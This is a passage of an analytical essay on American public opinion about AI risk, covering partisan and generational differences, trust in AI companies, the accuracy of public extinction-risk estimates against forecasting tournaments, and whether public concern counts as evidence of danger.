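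Several findings suggest party cues about AI are still fairly weak. Labow found that 39% of Americans trust neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trust the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that only about half of each party's supporters think their own party is better on the issue. About eight in ten adults say it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties.

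Naming politicians makes the partisan divide much larger. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump on AI regulation. This 65-point gap was still the smallest of any issue in the survey. Most of the gap presumably reflects opinions of Harris and Trump rather than of AI.

The best test would be to give people the same claim about AI and randomly vary which party it is attributed to. A related experiment, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, registered for August to November 2026, has some participants reflect on their economic identity before they divide $100 among organisations that deal with different consequences of AI. This could show whether thinking about identity changes people's priorities, but not whether they follow party leaders.

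Political alignment matters outside the United States too. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that Germans' support for legal requirements on AI in 2023 depended strongly on their politics and on whether they thought existing policy was adequate. But people's support for regulation may not reflect how worried they are, since parties also disagree about regulating many things that few people fear.

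### Could politics explain the rise among young adults?

Young Americans lean towards the Democrats, so a growing party divide over AI could make them look more worried even if age had no effect of its own. Age could also contribute to the party divide. Axios suggests that Democrats have become more negative about AI partly because younger voters, who are anxious about entry-level jobs, lean left.

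Pew's figures allow a rough check. Between 2023 and 2025, the share who were more concerned than excited rose by 5 points among Democrats and fell by 9 points among Republicans. If these changes were the same at every age, then concern in an age group where a share *s* are Democrats and the rest Republicans would change by

$$5s - 9(1-s) = 14s - 9$$

points. The table shows how Democratic each age group would have to be for party alone to explain what happened to it.

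| Age | Change in concern, 2023 to 2025 | Share of Democrats needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | +5 | 100% |
| 30–49 | 0 | 64% |
| 50–64 | −7 | 14% |
| 65 and over | −5 | 29% |

For party alone to explain the divergence between the age groups, everyone under 30 would have to be a Democrat, compared with only one in seven people aged 50 to 64. The exact shares are unreliable because each change has a margin of error of several points. But even allowing for sampling error, the younger group would have to be around 33 points more Democratic than the older one, which is probably well above the real difference. Party can therefore account for only a small part of the divergence, unless young Democrats reacted to events differently from older ones, in which case age would also matter.

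About half of the rise in concern among young adults since 2024 came after June 2025, and most of the evidence for a wide party divide also dates from after that month. Pew could settle the question for this later period by publishing its 2026 results by age within each party.

### Does knowledge widen the divide?

Teaching people more about AI should reduce disagreement if they disagree because they know too little, but Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, expects knowledge to increase disagreement on some issues. His theory of cultural cognition says that people tend to adopt the beliefs about risk that are normal in the group they identify with. One person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but it could lose them friends if their group disagrees with it. People who reason well can use that skill to defend their group's position, so knowledge may push opposing groups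 further apart.

Kahan, Peters and colleagues tested this on climate change in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*. Overall, knowledge made almost no difference to how concerned people were. Less concerned people answered an average of 12.6 out of 22 science and maths questions correctly, and more concerned people answered 12.3, according to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Do people with higher levels of “science aptitude” see more risk*.

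The average combined two opposite trends. Higher scores went with more concern about the climate among people who favour equality and collective responsibility, but with less concern among people who favour hierarchy and individual freedom.

To look for this pattern in opinions about AI, let *K* be a person's score on a test of AI knowledge, and let *G* be 1 for Democrats and −1 for Republicans. Worry is then

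$$W = a + bK + cG + dKG$$

and the gap between the parties is 2(*c* + *dK*). If *d* is positive, the gap grows with knowledge. In an invented case where *a* is 50, *b* is 0, and *c* and *d* are both 5, the parties are 10 points apart when *K* is 0 and 30 points apart when *K* is 2. If the parties are the same size, average worry is 50 throughout, so a study that ignored party would conclude that knowledge doesn't matter.

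Quinnipiac has published concern by party and concern by self-rated knowledge, but not by both together, so its figures don't allow this test. They do show that party explains little of why people who feel knowledgeable worry more. Strong concern is 19 points higher among people who say they know a great deal about AI than among those who say they know hardly anything. If Democrats, Republicans and independents were equally numerous, the different mix of parties in the two groups would account for only about 3 of those points.

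If researchers found that knowledge widens the party gap on AI, party loyalty wouldn't be the only possible explanation. Well-informed Democrats and Republicans may have read different newspapers for years and seen different evidence. Deliberative polls are a useful comparison because everyone receives the same material. If the parties converge in those polls but move further apart as people learn more in ordinary life, differences in the information they see are probably part of the reason.

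### Who trusts the people in charge?

Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly has fallen fastest among the young. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 with at least some trust fell from 30% in 2025 to 20% in 2026, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Among all adults, the share with at least some trust fell only from 31% to 27%.

In the same survey and year, the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose by 11 points. Lost trust may have made them more pessimistic, or they may have become pessimistic for other reasons, such as failing to find work, and blamed the companies afterwards.

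Party loyalty alone doesn't explain Gallup's results either. Republicans were the most trusting political group, but their trust fell from 41% to 35% while a Republican president was promoting AI. This was the largest drop of any party group.

Very few Americans think AI's leaders are on their side. The table gives Quinnipiac's results as percentages. The last column is recalculated to leave out people who said they didn't know enough or gave no answer.

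| Group | Leaders represent my interests | Leaders don't represent my interests | Don't know enough to say | Don't represent, among those with a view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generation Z | 8 | 52 | 39 | 87 |
| Millennials | 3 | 56 | 37 | 95 |
| Generation X | 4 | 46 | 47 | 92 |
| Baby Boomers | 5 | 43 | 51 | 90 |
| Silent Generation | 2 | 19 | 76 | 90 |
| Know a great deal about AI | 9 | 64 | 27 | 88 |
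| Know a good amount | 7 | 55 | 36 | 89 |
| Know just some | 3 | 43 | 50 | 93 |
| Know hardly anything | 1 | 29 | 69 | 97 |
| Democrats | 4 | 54 | 42 | 93 |
| Republicans | 5 | 35 | 56 | 88 |

People who feel they know a great deal about AI are more than twice as likely as those who feel they know hardly anything to say that its leaders don't represent them, but they are also slightly more likely to say that the leaders do. The two groups differ mainly in how many people have a view. Generations and parties also differ mainly in this way, and in every group about nine in ten people with a view feel unrepresented. Such widespread distrust could help explain why so many Americans worry about AI, but not why some worry more than others.

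Americans don't have much faith in the government to make up for this. Two-thirds doubt that government policy will ensure AI is used appropriately, and CBS News found that most people in every age group share this doubt. According to Anderson and Bishop, more Democrats trust the European Union to regulate AI than trust the United States (54% against 36%), while more Republicans trust the United States (54% against 33%).

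### Is it reasonable to rely on trust?

Almost nobody can check a technical claim about AI safety for themselves. A nurse who wants to know whether engineers can control the next model has to trust someone else's answer, just as engineers trust hers about medicine. Relying on trust is therefore reasonable if the people she trusts are more likely to make a claim when it is true than when it is false.

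Suppose she thinks an AI system is as likely to be safe as dangerous, and then somebody tells her it is safe. Her new odds should be

$$\frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{dangerous})}\times\frac{P(\text{reassurance}\mid\text{safe})}{P(\text{reassurance}\mid\text{dangerous})}$$

where the second fraction is again a likelihood ratio. A company that would call its product safe 95% of the time if it were safe, and 90% of the time if it were dangerous, has told her almost nothing, and her estimate that it is safe should rise from 50% to only about 51%. An independent tester who would give the same reassurance 90% of the time for a safe system and 30% for a dangerous one should raise her estimate to 75%. She doesn't need to understand the test to see the difference, only the incentives of the people who ran it.

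By this reasoning, a warning from an AI company should count for more than a reassurance, because it seems to go against the company's interests. Ortutay and Sanders report that even leaders of leading AI companies have called for a slowdown. Some critics reply that talk of extinction serves the companies by making their products seem powerful. If they are right, such warnings are weaker evidence than they seem, but outsiders may find it hard to judge whether they are.

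If the nurse distrusts a company, she has a reason to ignore its reassurances, which would leave her as worried as before. She may also have a reason to worry more, because how dangerous AI is depends partly on whether the companies that build it test it properly and report problems honestly. Evidence that they are careless is therefore evidence that AI is more dangerous.

Following a political party is easier to defend on questions of values than on questions of fact. A voter who shares a party's values can sensibly follow its lead on how to balance innovation against job protection. But whether AI could escape human control is a factual question, and shared values don't make politicians better at answering it. A voter would need some reason to think the party listens to good experts, and it would help to notice if the party changed its position only because its opponents took the other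 side.

It matters why young Americans' trust fell. If they lost trust because they learned that companies had released systems carelessly or replaced junior staff, their greater worry is partly informed reasoning, even if they know little about how AI works. Their worry is much less informed if they mostly absorbed a mood from friends and social media. Pollsters could begin to find out by asking people who have lost trust in AI companies what those companies did to lose it.

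## How accurate are the public's estimates of AI risk?

Testing the public's accuracy requires people's estimates of how likely something is, because worry can't be right or wrong in the way a forecast can. Polls give very different impressions of public opinion on the most extreme risk, that AI will wipe out humanity. The table combines results from the Quinnipiac University Poll, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) and Jain.

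| Poll | Answer | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| The Express Tribune, September 2026 | See at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds |
| Jain, May–June 2026 (registered voters) | Think it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |

These results don't contradict one another, since people can worry about extinction, or see a moderate risk of it, without thinking it likely.

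Some people may also be reporting a general feeling about AI. In September, 38% of Americans were very concerned about human survival, the same share who were very concerned about AI in general in March, according to Quinnipiac University (2026). We would expect fewer people to be very concerned about one extreme outcome than about AI as a whole, which includes issues such as jobs and privacy. But warnings about rogue AI agents preceded the September poll, so concern of every kind may have grown between the two polls.

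People who fear for human survival may be thinking of humans misusing AI rather than AI turning against its makers. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting by themselves. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans also worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

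Public estimates of extinction risk are hard to find by age. Only paying subscribers can see Jain's full breakdown, and Quinnipiac's headline figures cover the whole country. In Pew Research Center's latest survey, general concern varied little between the youngest and oldest adults, but the two groups may still differ in how likely they are to expect extinction.

### Calling extinction likely without making it a priority

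Only 6% of voters in Jain's poll ranked AI among their top two issues, but the headline seems too strong in saying that those who expect extinction but put other issues first "don't care". In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. On another question, which offered four options for the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Supporting a policy in a poll requires no sacrifice, but people who didn't care would have little reason to accept slower progress.

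Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. As evidence, he notes that voters oppose banning automation in most industries. The exceptions are software engineering and manufacturing, where workers already have the most exposure to AI. He compares this to the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights in the United States. Polls had shown that overturning it was unpopular, but not how badly doing so would hurt Republicans.

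The comparison is useful for predicting elections, but voters who found extinction merely theoretical would presumably not call it likely. Perhaps many of them use the word loosely. If "likely" means more than 50%, the average voter's estimate must be at least

$$0.27 \times 50\% = 13.5\%$$

even if everyone else put the chance at zero. That isn't far from expert opinion. Kestin and Soares cite a survey in which AI researchers gave an average of 16.2% for human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, although the median was only 5%. But if "likely" can mean something like "quite possible", the calculation fails, and we need to ask people for numbers.

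### One in 20 or one in 15 million?

Numerical estimates have a worse problem. Alongside a forecasting tournament in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100, and they answered in percentages. Researchers later asked the same group for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave examples of unlikely events, including dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The table gives the median answers, which Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, discusses in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

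| Extinction by 2100 | As a percentage | As odds, with examples | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The two best-known estimates, 5% and 1 in 15 million, are for extinction from all causes, not just AI. Estimates for AI alone dropped by nearly as much.

People gave lower numbers when asked for odds than when asked for percentages, but the format may not be the reason, because the examples changed at the same time. The respondents were also answering for a second time, and some may have taken the new question as a hint that their first answers were too high. To separate these causes, researchers could give one group the rare examples as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and ask another for odds with only everyday examples, such as rolling a five with a die. Both groups should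 be new to the question.

Some evidence suggests that the examples affected people's answers. When the researchers removed the least likely examples in follow-up work, several people chose the least likely of those that remained. These people may have had no number in mind and wanted to say that the risk was as small as anything on the list. If so, removing an example would change their answer even though their opinion stayed the same.

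The public's percentages may still be too high. People rarely see percentages below 1% in everyday life, so someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely may still write 1% or 2%. Karger says that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told an interviewer she had to be an optimist about AI causing human extinction. When the interviewer asked whether that meant there was no chance of it, she put the chance at about 15%.

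Examples can also make estimates more accurate. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the actual figure of about 1 in 50,000. The example raised her estimate, so examples don't always push people towards tiny numbers. But this is only one case, and Rodriguez could reason from what she knew about lightning and allergies, while nobody has comparable experience of extinction.

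The same people gave both answers, but the two could justify very different levels of spending on prevention. With a world population of 8 billion, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a chance of 1 in 30 million means about 270.

### Can polls still rank the risks?

People's comparisons between risks may be more reliable than their numerical estimates. The median estimate of extinction risk from AI was 40% of the median for all causes when people gave percentages, and 50% when they gave odds. The ratio changed little, even though the estimates fell by a factor of more than half a million when people used odds. This is weak evidence because AI is one of the causes of extinction, so anyone answering consistently has to rate it no higher than the total.

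Percentages can also hide differences between risks. Suppose a woman thinks the chance of extinction is 1 in 200 from AI and 1 in a million from an asteroid. If she rounds both up to 1%, a pollster will record them as equally likely, although she thinks extinction from AI is 5,000 times more likely. And if one poll asks about AI as a percentage while another asks about asteroids as odds, AI may rank higher just because of the format. Asking directly which of the two is more likely to kill everyone would avoid both problems.

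Comparing the public with specialists is even less reliable. In the tournament, the median superforecaster put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% and the median AI expert at 3%. The public's 2% falls between them, but its 1 in 30 million is more than 100,000 times lower than the superforecasters' figure. At the time of the interview, the institute hadn't asked experts or superforecasters the question using odds and examples. Their answers might change less, because many had considered the question before. Until someone tests this, we can't say whether the public is more or less alarmed than they are.

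Question format is a smaller problem for trends, as long as the question stays the same. For example, YouGov found that liberals' concern about AI ending humanity has risen since 2023, and a fixed wording is unlikely to have produced that rise.

Waiting to see what happens won't settle which numbers are right. One common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

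$$B = (p-o)^2$$

Lower scores are better. If humanity survives until 2100, an extinction forecast of 5% will score 0.0025 and one of 1 in 15 million will score almost exactly zero. For comparison, *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the language model GPT-4.5 on ForecastBench, the institute's regular test of forecasting. That difference of 0.02 is eight times the difference between the two extinction forecasts' scores, although the forecasts themselves differ by a factor of 750,000.

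Karger's solution is to ask people about rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning, in different ways and find out which way gives the most accurate answers. Early results suggested that some ways worked better than others. Karger admits that it is difficult to know whether a method that works for lightning also works for an event with no past cases.

### What happened to earlier forecasts

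Forecasters can, however, check their predictions about the next few years. The 2022 tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, and 38 of its 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. A typical member of the public would have ranked around the 3rd percentile.

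Part of this gap may come from the same difficulty with small probabilities. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, so anyone who routinely gave such events a 5% or 10% chance would have lost points. This also helps explain why the specialists, as individuals, failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

The public also does worse on ForecastBench, where the median public forecaster ranked 22nd in October 2025, below superforecasters and many AI models. AI has improved since then, and the institute announced in July 2026 that the best AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

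Everyone in the tournament made poor forecasts about AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened. The first three rows cover test scores that language models achieved, and all figures are percentages.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1 | 43.5 |
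| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |

The experts were less surprised than the superforecasters. If the four results were independent, the likelihood ratio in the experts' favour would be

$$\frac{0.214 \times 0.25 \times 0.435 \times 0.086}{0.093 \times 0.072 \times 0.201 \times 0.023} \approx 65$$

But the results are far from independent, because they all came from language models improving faster than most people expected. It would be fairer to count them as one or two surprises, which makes the experts' advantage much smaller.

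These results give little reason to prefer the experts' 3% estimate for extinction to the superforecasters' 0.38%, because the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. Karger had also compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found that their short-term forecasts hardly differed. People who disagree about extinction seem to disagree mainly about things that the next few years won't settle, such as how well governments and companies will respond to more powerful systems.

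Taking the median of many forecasts made the tournament's predictions more accurate by about one standard deviation, because individual errors partly cancel out. A poll's median could therefore in principle be a good estimate even if most respondents are poor forecasters. But taking the median doesn't help when everyone makes the same mistake. The median of several hundred people's answers still fell by a factor of 750,000 after one change to the survey.

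### Almost everyone expected too little

More recent forecasts have erred in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The table shows some of the forecasts.

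| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
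| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solving a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's comparison is informal, and he chose the forecasts, including several of his own. The misses also aren't independent. Progress sped up after 2024, so anyone who expected a return to the older trend would have been wrong on most of these subjects. Still, it is hard to find a set of capability forecasts from 2025 that would make AI look overhyped.

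Forecasts of AI's effects on society were more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. So the public could be wrong about how fast AI will improve without being equally wrong about how much harm it will do, because harm also depends on how people use and control the technology.

### Slower progress, worse results

Results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in April and May 2026 suggest that the public's fear of AI does not come from overestimating its capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel to track the forecasts of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and reported these results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

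| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI will have a positive impact on the United States over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| AI will make people better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |
| Median year when AI completes 8-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

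The public expects slower AI progress than either group of specialists and is less optimistic about the results. It also expects AI to matter less. On a scale of technological importance where 7 is comparable to credit cards, 8 to electricity and 9 to agriculture, the public expected AI to reach 7.25 by 2040, while the experts expected 8.06.

The public again underestimated the pace of AI progress on the one short-term question with early results. It expected that by the end of 2026, the longest software task AI could complete with 80% success would be one that takes a skilled person 3 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Experts' median forecast was only slightly higher than the public's, at 3.4 hours.

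The 42.0% figure probably overstates how many Americans are optimistic about AI. In Pew's February 2026 survey, only about one in seven of the youngest and oldest adults expected AI to have a positive effect on society. The two surveys used different questions and answer options, but a gap that large suggests the panel's public members are unusually hopeful about AI. If so, ordinary Americans disagree with the experts even more than the panel's results suggest.

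The experts could be wrong too. People who choose to work on AI probably already think well of it, and 20-year forecasts can't be scored until the 2040s. Experts and the public agree about relationships, a subject that a lonely teenager's parents may know as well as a machine learning researcher does. Their disagreement on other subjects therefore isn't just a general difference between optimists and pessimists.

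### A dispute over the panel's wording

The wording of the panel's questions has also caused problems. Its first survey, in 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked panelists what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the closest to reality. The institute initially reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability experts gave to that scenario.

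Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Two experts with different expectations should both answer 23% if one sees a 23% chance that progress will be so rapid that the whole panel votes for that scenario, and otherwise expects no votes for it, while the other is certain that progress will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid.

The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that had announced the panel, after a blogger called titotal and others explained the error. The report now presents the result as experts' predictions of the share of panelists who will choose each scenario.

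Another objection, which the institute didn't accept, was that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, leaving panelists no option for less. A co-author of the report replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so anyone who expected less could still choose "slow", and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. In that scenario, AI still rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems in 2030, but according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026. The scenario also included household robots that can load a dishwasher, so AI may be well ahead of the scenario in one area and behind it in another. This makes it hard to know what a panelist who chose "slow" was predicting.

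## Is public concern evidence that AI is dangerous?

Public concern is evidence that AI is dangerous if people would be more likely to worry this much about a dangerous technology than about a safe one. This could be true even though the public has a poor record of forecasting AI. A smoke alarm can't estimate the size of a fire, but it is still useful because it sounds more often when there is a fire than when there isn't.

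The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely. Suppose someone who hasn't seen any polls thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a serious risk and a 90% chance that the risk is slight. She also thinks that most people would be concerned with probability 0.9 if the risk were serious, and 0.7 if it were slight, since people can worry about a new technology for many other reasons. When she learns that most people are concerned, her odds become

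$$\frac{P(\text{serious})}{P(\text{slight})}\times\frac{P(\text{concern}\mid\text{serious})}{P(\text{concern}\mid\text{slight})}=\frac{0.1}{0.9}\times\frac{0.9}{0.7}=\frac{1}{7}$$

Odds of one to seven are a probability of 12.5%, so the poll has raised her estimate by only 2.5 percentage points. Most of the concern behind the 0.9 would have been there anyway, which makes that figure weaker evidence than it looks by itself.

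If most people had been unconcerned, the ratio would have been 0.1/0.3, and her estimate would have dropped to about 3.6%. With these numbers, a calm public would be stronger evidence of safety than a worried public is of danger. By the same reasoning, anyone who would have found public calm reassuring should find public worry at least slightly alarming.

These probabilities are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones because we can observe only one history of AI. But people who cite polls as evidence of danger implicitly assume a ratio above 1, and it is reasonable to ask them why.

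### Why the cause of the worry matters

The four explanations of public concern imply different ratios because they differ in how likely it is that most people would be concerned if the risk were slight. If the risk were serious, that probability would be 0.9 under every explanation in the table, whose numbers are also invented.

| Explanation of the concern | Probability of concern if the risk is slight | Likelihood ratio | A 10% estimate becomes |
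| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age or birth cohort | 0.9 | 1.0 | 10% |
| Familiarity | 0.8 | 1.1 | 11% |
| Dread | 0.8 | 1.1 | 11% |
| Informed reasoning | 0.3 | 3.0 | 25% |
| Unknown, all four equally likely | 0.7 | 1.3 | 12.5% |

If people worried about AI only because of their age or when they were born, they would worry just as much about a harmless AI, so their concern would not be evidence about the risk. Concern shaped by experience with AI is slightly better evidence, because people who use chatbots see some of their faults. But how a chatbot handles an email or a recipe is weak evidence about whether a much more powerful system would escape human control.

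Dread is harder to assess. An AI system that nobody can control is more dangerous than one that somebody can, so people who dread AI because it seems uncontrollable are reacting to something relevant. But films could make AI seem uncontrollable whether or not it is.

Informed reasoning gives the highest ratio because people who follow the evidence would mostly be calm if it were reassuring. Learning that people worry for this reason would raise the estimate from 12.5% to 25%, while learning that they worry out of dread would lower it to 11%. A good study of why people worry could therefore be more informative about AI than another poll of how many people worry.

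None of the explanations lowers the estimate below the original 10%. A man might fear a bridge because he once had a nightmare about it. The nightmare isn't evidence either way about whether the bridge is sound, and an engineer might still find a crack. Philosophers call rejecting a belief just because of where it came from the genetic fallacy. Showing that young people picked up their worry from social media would remove one reason to think AI is dangerous but leave the other reasons unchanged.

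Public concern would be evidence that AI is safe only if people worried more when the risk was low than when it was high. This could happen if companies that study the dangers of their systems and publish what they find both alarm the public and reduce the danger, while careless companies do neither. Concern may also lead governments to regulate, which could lower the risk. The likelihood ratio could therefore be below 1 in principle, but that would need a separate argument.

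### When is a majority likely to be right?

A more optimistic argument is that individuals may be unreliable, but a large majority of them is unlikely to be wrong. The classic version is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. As Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, Condorcet considered a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each person is right with the same probability *p*, and their votes are independent, the chance that a majority of *n* people (an odd number) is right is

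$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If *p* is above one half, this probability approaches certainty as the group grows, but if *p* is below one half, a large group is almost certain to be wrong.

| Chance that each person is right | Majority of 101 is right | Majority of 1,001 is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| 49% | 42% | 26% |
| 51% | 58% | 74% |
| 60% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

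The theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer, so it doesn't apply to concern as such. It can apply to a forecast that AI will kill a large number of people by 2100. Pew's question about whether AI will have a negative effect on society is somewhere in between, since two people could agree about everything AI will do and still disagree about whether it was bad.

It is also unclear whether members of the public are right more often than chance. People who judge well in general can still do badly on some kinds of questions, such as those where the most striking evidence is misleading. The public's forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low, and nobody has scored its forecasts of catastrophe for accuracy.

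Independence is the least realistic condition. To see how much depends on it, imagine a poll of 1,000 people in which 520 say that AI is dangerous and 480 say that it isn't. If each person has a 60% chance of being right whichever answer is true, and they judge independently, the likelihood ratio is

$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{520-480}=1.5^{40}\approx 11\text{ million}$$

If people judged AI risk independently, a 52% majority should make someone who had thought the risk was probably slight almost certain that it was serious. That conclusion is implausible, so the sensible response is to give up the assumption of independence.

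A secret ballot doesn't make votes independent in the necessary sense, because the same things may have influenced the voters. Two retired people in different states, who have never met, may have watched the same interview with a worried scientist. The Encyclopedia calls such influences common causes, and they include shared evidence, ways of thinking and circumstances. When a shared source misleads one person, others who relied on it are likely to be wrong too.

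### A thousand people who read the same news

There is a standard way to estimate how much information is lost. Let *v* be the variance of one person's judgment, which measures how much it tends to differ from the average, and let *r* be the correlation between any two people's judgments. The average of *n* independent judgments has a variance of *v*/*n*. With correlation, the variance is

$$\frac{v\,[1+(n-1)r]}{n}$$

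Setting this equal to the variance of a smaller number of independent judgments gives an effective number of people:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

If the correlation (*r*) between any two people is 0.1, which is hardly noticeable in a single pair, 1,000 people provide as much information as about 10 independent ones. Adding more people barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent people can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 10 in this case.

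| People asked | Effective number if *r* = 0.01 | Effective number if *r* = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 |

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) reached the same general conclusion, that any set of sources with related errors is worth a smaller number of independent ones. As a rough illustration, scaling the imaginary poll down to 10 people reduces the majority from 40 to 0.4 and the likelihood ratio from 11 million to 1.5 to the power of 0.4, or about 1.18. That would raise an estimate of 10% to less than 12%.

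Even so, a random sample of 1,000 Americans measures what Americans think to within about 3 points. It is much less precise as evidence about AI, and the published margin of error doesn't reflect that.

The correlation between people's judgments of AI could be much higher or lower than 0.1. A single poll can't measure it, because answers to one question don't show whether 500 people reasoned separately or read the same article. Researchers would need to ask many questions with known answers and check whether people tend to get the same ones wrong.

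The effective number also doesn't determine how often a majority is right. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) gives an example in which everyone copies a single source 10% of the time and everyone judges independently the other 90%. Any two people's judgments then have a correlation of 0.1. If each person (and the source) is right 60% of the time, a majority of 1,000 people is right about

$$0.1\times 0.6+0.9\times 1=96\%$$

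of the time, whereas a majority of 10 independent people is right only about 73% of the time, counting ties as half right. So the pattern of copying matters as well as the amount. Unfortunately, the favourable pattern in this example isn't a very good description of opinion about AI. Most people get some of their information from widely shared sources all the time, instead of usually ignoring the news and occasionally all repeating it.

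A revised jury theorem, also described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fits that situation better. It allows the shared evidence to be helpful on some questions and misleading on others. Once everyone has the same evidence, a very large majority is right whenever the evidence is helpful and wrong whenever it is misleading. If the available evidence is helpful on 70% of questions like this one, misleading on 20% and neutral on 10%, the largest possible crowd is right

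$$0.70+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.10=75\%$$

of the time. If it is equally accurate whether the risk is serious or slight, the likelihood ratio for its verdict is 0.75/0.25, or 3, the same as for informed reasoning in the earlier table. A million people can't improve on that unless some of them have evidence of their own.

Averaging people's numerical estimates has a similar limit. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) notes that averages can be surprisingly accurate in elections, game shows and prediction markets, but that sports bettors make systematically biased predictions, so their average may be inaccurate.

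### What if the public is repeating the experts?

Seeing a neighbour leave home with an umbrella is evidence of rain for someone who missed the weather forecast, but not for someone who heard it, if the neighbour was only following the forecast. Statisticians say that the forecast "screens off" the umbrella, meaning that once we know the forecast, seeing the umbrella no longer changes the probability of rain.

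Public concern about AI could work in the same way. Suppose that experts would warn the public with probability 0.9 if the risk were serious and 0.5 if it were slight, and that most people become concerned with probability 0.95 after a warning and 0.45 without one. The public has no other information. The chance of majority concern is then

$$0.9\times0.95+0.1\times0.45=0.9$$

if the risk is serious, and

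$$0.5\times0.95+0.5\times0.45=0.7$$

if it is slight. These are the probabilities from the first example, so someone who knows only about the public's concern should again raise an estimate of 10% to 12.5%. Someone who knows only about the experts' warning should raise it to about 16.7%, because the ratio for the warning is 0.9/0.5. And someone who knows about both should stay at 16.7%. Counting the worried public as a second reason would be counting the warning twice.

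Americans don't simply repeat expert opinion, though. In the forecasting panel's spring 2026 survey, the public expected slower progress than the experts did and was less optimistic about its results.

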